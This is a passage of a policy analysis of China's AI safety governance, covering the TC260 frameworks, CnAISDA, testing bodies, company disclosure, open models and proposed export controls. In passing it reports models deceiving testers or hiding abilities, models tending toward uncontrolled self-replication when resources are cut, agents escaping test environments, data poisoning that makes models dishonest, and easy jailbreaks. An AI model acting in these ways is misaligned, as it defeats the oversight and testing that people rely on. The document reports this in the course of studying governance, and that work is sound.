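Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control repeats, almost word for word, what Xi said in Shanghai two months earlier about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so the two are not independent evidence of concern. Version 3.0 also discusses models that deceive their testers, which Xi did not mention. That passage is better evidence that experts around the CAC follow the research themselves.

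Many of the other risks on the list have little to do with catastrophe. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, points to illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and pressure on carbon targets. The drafters also classify foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent safety risk, and an appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. The United States would not vote for an ISO text with these passages, and its allies probably wouldn't either. If the drafters were writing mainly for adoption by ISO, they made their task needlessly hard. The same passages might appeal to WAICO's members, and version 3.0 names WAICO as a place to align technical standards.

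The drafters call innovation the first priority and, in the same paragraph, propose research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

### What legal force it has

None of the three versions is legally binding, although AGORA, a research database of AI laws and policies, marks version 1.0 as "enacted" in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. When the CAC announced version 2.0, it called the framework a technical document of the standards committee, which ranks it below even China's voluntary national standards.

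The framework matters because it tends to lead to national standards, then to rules for particular industries, and finally to procedures inside companies, according to OhmyNews. TC260 has moved quickly. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it released a draft outline of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and some of those on labelling AI-made content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, treats grading as one of that version's main changes. The grade depends on how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

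TC260 also issues practice guides, which are not binding either. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, two of China's largest state banks and the emergency management ministry's data centre helped draft a TC260 guide on using AI safely, which was circulated for comment in January 2026. The work is more than symbolic because these organisations will have to apply the guidance themselves.

But TC260 can't turn every warning into a requirement, because some of the tests don't exist yet. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' guardrails. His comments appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that China's national radio republished online.

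### Two readings of version 2.0

Sheehan and Singer, writing for Carnegie a month after version 2.0 of the framework appeared, treat it as evidence of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers see AI risk. They conclude that its main audience is in China, and that abroad it is an example for other countries to follow. The CAC released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a different initiative about spreading AI through the economy. Version 1.0 had also already led to Chinese standards. Version 2.0 did come with an official English translation and refer to international consensus, which supports the idea that it was mainly for foreigners.

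Colville is more suspicious. His main evidence about the framework, in the China Media Project article, is an official expert commentator's promise that it would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. He takes this as a sign that the vocabulary of AI safety serves China's national strategy.

The quotation supports the standards explanation, since someone chosen to explain the framework gave exports as a reason for it. But Colville doesn't name the expert or describe the rest of the commentary. The quotation would be much stronger evidence if it stated the framework's purpose than if it came last in a list of benefits.

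The reasons an expert gives also depend on the audience. Chinese companies pay for much of the safety testing. A regulator who feared catastrophe might still tell them that compliance would help them sell abroad, because they would find that more convincing than a warning about human extinction.

Other official commentaries emphasize human control of AI and human survival instead. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control, and that it should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained the new principle on loss of control as a guard against risks to human survival. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* describes both. Quoting only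 the sentence about exports gives a different impression from quoting only Wang or Hong.

Sheehan and Singer focus on what Chinese experts believe, and Colville focuses on what the government wants to gain, so both readings could be right. Experts can write about their worries while the officials who publish their work think about exports. Singer and his co-authors described CnAISDA's founding in much the same way.

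The CAC also has its own interests. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has become cautious about issuing new binding AI rules, and that the yearly updates through TC260 maintain its influence. A regulator competing with the industry ministry and the planning commission would have reason to publish a new framework every year, whatever it thought about AI risk or foreign markets.

Version 3.0, again released as part of Cybersecurity Week, has had a more obvious diplomatic use. On 15 September 2026, the day after its release, foreign reporters asked the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about American researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), he cited the new framework in his reply. That doesn't show why TC260 wrote it, because a spokesman will use whatever the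 government has just published.

### CnAISDA's part in standards

CnAISDA is not a standards committee. According to the official announcement of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research bodies and companies drafted it under the CAC's guidance. The announcement names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, but not CnAISDA. OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations took part.

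Individual members are more active. Wang Yingchun's laboratory belongs to the network, and CAICT has long worked on standards for the industry ministry. In July 2025 CAICT led the drafting of the company commitments that CnAISDA released in Shanghai, and presented them with fellow members Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, the commitments add sections on international cooperation and frontier risks to the 2024 pledge. CAICT said it would help companies carry them out through disclosure and testing. Testing compliance requires a method, which CAICT could later propose as a standard, though the pledge itself is not one.

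The Safety Capability Maturity Model is closer to a standard. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented it at CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026. A maturity model grades how well an organisation works. Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known one for software in the late 1980s, with five levels from improvised work to continuous improvement. China has had a five-level national standard of this kind for data security since 2019, so a maturity model for AI safety could become a national standard in the same way.

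Such a model suits companies that want a certificate to show foreign customers. It is less suited to preventing a catastrophe, because it grades the developer's procedures rather than the product. A laboratory could keep excellent records, train its staff well and still release a model that helps people make a virus. But the certificate would also improve safety if the higher levels required developers to test for dangerous abilities and hold back models that failed.

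China didn't need CnAISDA to write standards, which is the main problem with the standards explanation. TC260 released version 1.0 five months before the Paris launch, and CAICT could already take proposals to international bodies. But China lacked foreign experts' trust. The WAPI vote showed that Beijing can't force ISO and IEC to adopt a standard, and scientists such as Andrew Yao are better placed than a cyberspace regulator to persuade foreign colleagues that a Chinese test is sound. CnAISDA's discussions of mutual recognition are consistent with an effort to win that trust. Standards were probably part of the attraction, and the Chinese delegates in Paris resented Western control of model testing. However, there is little public evidence of CnAISDA's own standards work, and most of it dates from after the approval.

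### Would a worried government do the same?

A government that feared catastrophe would also want influence over standards, to get other countries to test their models strictly. Reuters reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology they can govern through standards, regulation and state oversight. Policymakers with that view would probably write more standards if they became more worried. China is therefore about as likely to seek influence over standards whether or not it fears catastrophe, so its doing so is little evidence of its motive. What it wants the standards to contain is more useful evidence.

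| Part of the standard | Mainly for sales | Mainly against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous abilities | Set where Chinese models pass | Set where the danger begins, even if leading Chinese models fail |
| Open models | Few extra duties, with openness counted as a safeguard | Strict tests before release, because nobody can recall a copy |
| Testing | Companies' own results are enough | Outside testers also check whether a model is hiding its abilities |
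| After a failed test | Disclosure or a promise to improve | No release until the developer fixes the problem |

A standard's strictness alone is weak evidence of concern about risk, because a strict rule can be a way to hurt competitors. Version 3.0 could support rules that hurt either American or Chinese companies. It criticises closed models, the kind leading American companies sell, because the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. It also admits that users can strip the safeguards from open models, and that developers can't update every copy. A standard that required outside audits of safeguards would be harder on American companies. One that required developers to be able to repair or withdraw every copy of a dangerous model would be much harder on Chinese companies, and a government would propose it only if it had a strong reason other than sales.

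The evidence on testing slightly favors the risk explanation. In the CCTV report that 央广网 republished, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said version 3.0 combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A government interested only in exports might still want outside checks, since foreign buyers trust them more than companies' own assessments, but it would have less reason to care about models that deliberately underperform in tests.

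China has begun to draft a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse calls the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. If the Standardization Administration of China later proposes the text to ISO and IEC, observers could compare the Chinese and international drafts to see which safety requirements China dropped to win votes.

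## What China requires, tests and pays for at home

Rules, tests and budgets inside China are the best public evidence of what the Party cares about. They can delay products, drive customers away or use up public money, and they are aimed mainly at people in China. A mandatory safety standard for AI agents, for example, would take Chinese companies time and money to meet even if no other country copied it. A government that only wanted to look responsible abroad would have little reason to accept these drawbacks. However, most of this evidence dates from after February 2025, so it is a better guide to the Party's current priorities than to why it approved CnAISDA.

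### What the rules check

The Party has slowed China's AI industry before. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and they released several major products only after the rules took effect that August, according to Reuters. The delay was expensive because American companies were already selling chatbots. To know what it shows about the Party's worries, we need to know what the CAC wanted to check.

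The 2023 measures cover AI services for the public in China. Companies have to assess their models and then, as China Media Project notes, file them with the CAC before launch. A technical document that TC260 issued in 2024 explains how to do the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks on TC260's list, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

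These tests are demanding, but they mostly cover content. China's first national standards on AI security, which followed in 2025, also dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

The rules also exempt some activities that might lead to a catastrophe. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek explained that regulation focuses on companies that provide AI services, and exempts research and the open-sourcing of models. They thought this was good for innovation but wanted more caution with frontier models, as AI Safety in China reports. Under these exemptions, a laboratory could use a dangerous model internally, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), without the checks required for a public chatbot.

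China has since added several rules and drafts. The table draws mainly on AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) and on NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays reporting by The New York Times.

| Rule | Status | Main content | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Adopted October 2025 | The state will support AI research and improve risk monitoring | No new duties for developers |
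| Ethics review measures | Issued April 2026 | Committees must review AI projects before they begin | Depends on standards still to come |
| AI companion rules | In force since July 2026 | Companies must respond when users are in danger; no virtual partners for minors | Not covered |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Developers must be able to detect and block improper behaviour | Names "operational loss of control" as a risk |
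| Cybercrime law | Draft | Companies must stop people from using models to write malicious code | Cyberattacks only |

None of these rules requires a company to test whether its model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Only the draft cybercrime law would oblige developers to prevent AI-assisted hacking. On loss of control, companies must intervene when agents misbehave, and the mandatory standard for agents may eventually add tests. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one proposed AI law, says Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

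Companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities since 2025, but not to the public, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, also from 2025, give large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most severe kind of incident. They don't mention loss of control.

When safety and business conflicted in the rules on AI companions, regulators weakened one protection and strengthened others. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final version only requires companies to take "necessary" measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But it has stricter protections for children, including parental consent for users under 14. Regulators were willing to ban a whole product for minors because of its emotional effects,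 so they do restrict companies for reasons other than politics.

China's lack of a legal duty to test for catastrophic risk doesn't prove that the Party is unconcerned. Neither Britain nor the American federal government imposed one in February 2025, yet both had safety institutes that tested models by agreement with companies. The lack is stronger evidence of unconcern in China, though, because Chinese regulators already check models before launch, and adding questions about pathogens to a mandatory test would take fairly little extra work.

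### Who tests for catastrophic risk

Testing therefore depends on institutions that choose to do it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed member of CnAISDA, has published the most detailed work. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI released a framework covering seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

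The framework has two thresholds. Below a yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Above that line, the model needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or use. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found none past a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the testers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used the British AISI's testing software.

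In a separate study, its researchers put 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden increase in workload or a cut in computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. A later update to the main evaluation found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects if 1–5% of its training data was false.

The laboratory can bring such findings into policy through its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks. Concordia AI also joined the group. But the laboratory has no power to stop a company from releasing a model that crosses a red line. It also builds its own models, and ChinaTalk observes that all of China's largest state-backed safety institutions have many functions besides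 safety.

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has tested models since 2024. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) for the risks of using them to write code. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI. Concordia AI reports that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

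Companies register for these tests voluntarily, and CAICT usually publishes the results without naming the models. Without the names, customers can't tell which products are riskiest, so companies have little commercial reason to fix them. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of that year covered only some of the new subjects, according to Concordia AI. The expanded benchmark is therefore limited evidence of concern about these risks until CAICT runs the new tests and reports the results.

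Beijing-AISI, which works for the city of Beijing, has published technical research and an audit tool for OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. Neither the research nor the tool tests for catastrophic risk.

Concordia AI works closely with several state bodies but is not one itself. Its monitoring platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide and tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and reports that all four risks rose sharply over the previous year. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China.

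These organisations do more than repeat slogans about human control, but their work is better evidence of concern among Chinese specialists than in the Party leadership, because nobody has ordered companies to act on the results. The Shanghai laboratory also published its main evaluations in English, so its intended readers included foreign scientists.

### What companies promise and disclose

In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. The commitments closely resembled those that AI companies from several countries had made at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek did not sign the version that CnAISDA released in July 2025, and CnAISDA evidently could not make it sign. In February 2026, 13 companies signed commitments on agents through the same alliance.

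It is hard to tell whether companies keep these promises. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories to the original Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. To judge compliance with the Chinese version, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies disclose, and two counts give very different impressions.

Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported the results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers from 2021 to September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine releases had results available by launch.

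The figures are compatible. A company that released 100 models and published results for one would count as a reporting company in the first study but have a rate of 1% in the second. SemiAnalysis also included old releases from years when few developers anywhere published such tests. More importantly, it found that no major Chinese developer had published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers for a frontier text model. Some may have run them privately, but outsiders can't check.

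Government policy can reduce disclosure too. Z.ai published a list on its website of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the flaws were already public knowledge. The company later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville. A government may have good reasons to control information about unpatched flaws, but the same practice would make it harder for other countries to learn of a serious accident.

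Some companies have recently done more. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began hiring ten researchers. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the company promised the researchers computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. If ByteDance keeps that promise, it will give up computing power it could have used for products. Chinese state-backed media called the team the first such division at a Chinese frontier laboratory, which suggests that little of this kind existed when companies signed their pledges in 2024.

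### Weak safeguards, will and capacity

Tests of the models support a fairly negative view. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that in late 2025 the China Media Project easily got leading DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give dangerous information about weapons and drugs. It asks why a country so devoted to regulating AI lags behind the lightly regulated United States on a basic safety problem.

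*Red Lines*, a 2026 report from an American think tank, states that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure appears to come from American government tests in 2025, so it may not apply to newer models.

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' broader safety practices. In December 2025 every Chinese company in its index got a grade in the D range, and none had a public framework for managing severe risks, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. But the reviewers said China's rules on labelling and incident reporting made its companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

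The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gives less support to a simple contrast between countries. Three companies failed: China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Mistral came last although the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI laws, so a company's bad grade is poor evidence of what its government wants.

Chinese companies may also lack the means to do better. Besides the chip shortage that Graylin and colleagues heard about in Shanghai, they are short of money for safety work. According to ChinaTalk, this lack of money is a bigger obstacle than ideology. Western donors give an estimated $250–600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety organisations in China have almost no funding. Most Chinese charitable donations come from companies and go mainly to established causes such as health and education.

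The Party's choices cause part of this shortage. Its laws put charities under Party leadership and make foreign funding difficult, because it doesn't want independent organisations to set political priorities. It can't easily blame a lack of private safety funding when it restricts the private groups that might do the work. The Party treats groups in many other fields the same way, so these restrictions aren't evidence that it is unconcerned about AI risk.

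The same companies meet strict rules on political content, which is the strongest argument against the capacity explanation. They find the staff and computing power to pass the CAC's tests because they can't legally launch otherwise. If the Party had demanded equally strong safeguards against weapons questions, the companies would probably have strengthened theirs. This fits the political-control explanation.

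But making an open model safe against determined criminals is much harder than censoring a chatbot, because criminals can retrain the model. A company can catch political content by placing extra filters around its own chatbot, and Chinese law doesn't require it to control every copy downloaded abroad. Weak safeguards show that preventing weapons misuse has had lower priority than political control, but they don't show how low.

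### Adoption targets and safety money

The government's support for AI development is much easier to measure than its support for safety. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces the "AI+" plan to the government's 2024 work report, before CnAISDA existed. In August 2025, the State Council added adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

China seems to have no comparable target for safety, such as a share of frontier models that outside testers must examine. Chinese officials often compete to meet numerical goals, so a local official who wants a promotion has more reason to help a factory adopt agents than to ask whether those agents are safe.

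Adoption differs from frontier development, so a government could want every hospital to use today's AI and still fear a system that improves itself. The adoption targets conflict more directly with concern about agents, because a flaw in a popular agent would affect far more users if 90% of them had it. China's cybersecurity agencies issued repeated warnings about OpenClaw in early 2026, and TC260 started work on agent standards. They were trying to make fast adoption safer and did not ask to slow it.

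RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups and public support for computing power and laboratories. It says Beijing wants AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030. No reliable public total exists for the Chinese state's spending on AI safety, partly because the money goes to think tanks and laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that also do many other things.

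The British institute's annual budget of about $68 million is less than 1% of that one Chinese fund, although the fund will spend its money over several years. The Chinese government could have paid for an institute of that size when it approved CnAISDA. A lack of money may explain why independent safety groups are weak, but not why CnAISDA had no visible budget.

### Open models

Beijing also has many reasons to favour open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* lists goodwill, attention from investors and possible cloud business. Open release suits companies short of chips, because users run the models on their own computers. In Trivium China's podcast on the dispute over slowing AI, Kendra Schaefer discusses an estimate that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones.

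Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written before the export proposals of October 2026, argues that officials weren't worried enough about the security risks to think a block necessary, because the government had the power to limit open releases, which can't be undone, and hadn't used it. That inaction is good evidence about their priorities, since a ban on the most capable open models would have had downsides that only a worried government had much reason to accept.

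They may still have seen a danger but thought that current models were not yet dangerous enough, or that American models posed the same risks anyway. Open models can also help defenders. Reuters reports that Hugging Face used one from Z.ai to investigate the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

Official policy on open models may be becoming more selective. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* says Xi has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has linked it to compliance systems and a standards body has begun drafting rules for releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that Beijing may apply different rules to different levels of risk. A tiered system could keep most of the commercial benefit and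 still stop the most dangerous releases. How strongly it showed concern about risk would depend on whether any leading Chinese model was ever placed in the highest-risk tier.

Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open models. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she expects that Beijing would restrict releases without telling other countries much about the incident.

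### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporting some would require a licence, and exporting others would be banned. Companies immediately had to register planned transfers, including those already under way. The controls themselves were still a draft on 20 November, and their scope was unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

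The Commerce Ministry said the export controls were for safety. A spokesperson said they would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Parts of the draft fit that explanation. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the technologies that companies could not export under it, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments and copying itself. Safety institutes test for similar abilities. No rule requires Chinese developers to measure these abilities before using a model in China, so an export rule could be the first to make many companies measure them.

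The same clause has limits as a safety measure. An AI system that can escape from a test environment is dangerous wherever it runs, and an export ban would leave it in China. A government whose main fear was loss of control would also restrict how companies develop and use such a system. A ban on exports alone makes more sense if the government wants to keep a powerful cyber weapon away from foreigners.

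The rules for frontier models look even more like technology protection. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of several criteria:

- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.
- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, popularity, training efficiency or safety.

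The last criterion makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China than as a safety rule, because a company could need a licence for a model that was among the ten safest in the world. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the frontier-model controls as mainly about intellectual property and the controls on cyber abilities and training data as mainly about state security, and says Xi regards the two aims as connected. It reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold, while four Chinese models had already reached 2 trillion parameters.

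Other parts of the proposal have little to do with dangerous AI. They include controls on chip design, large computing clusters and software that combines different makers' chips, according to The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*. The registration rule also covers deals that would put Chinese technology under foreign ownership. Beijing had earlier forced the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. The article concludes that China is giving itself a way to slow or stop the spread of its technology when it wants.

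Foreigners could still use the models as an online service, which the article takes as a sign that Beijing wants to keep them dependent on Chinese providers. This argument is weaker than the article's others, because a regulator worried about misuse would also treat online access differently from downloads. A provider can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can do this with a downloaded copy.

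Under the proposed rules, technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open models could get automatic licences. The ministries could therefore stop the release of a dangerous open model, but they are telling companies to expect approval. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, which a safety rule should discourage.

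The draft probably serves several aims, and protecting technology and state security rank above protecting against catastrophe. How the ministries apply it could change that judgement. If they refused a licence for a popular open model because it had failed a test for biological or cyber misuse, China would be giving up users abroad for the sake of safety. The rules would instead serve as industrial policy if the ministries refused licences only when a foreign company wanted to buy the developer.
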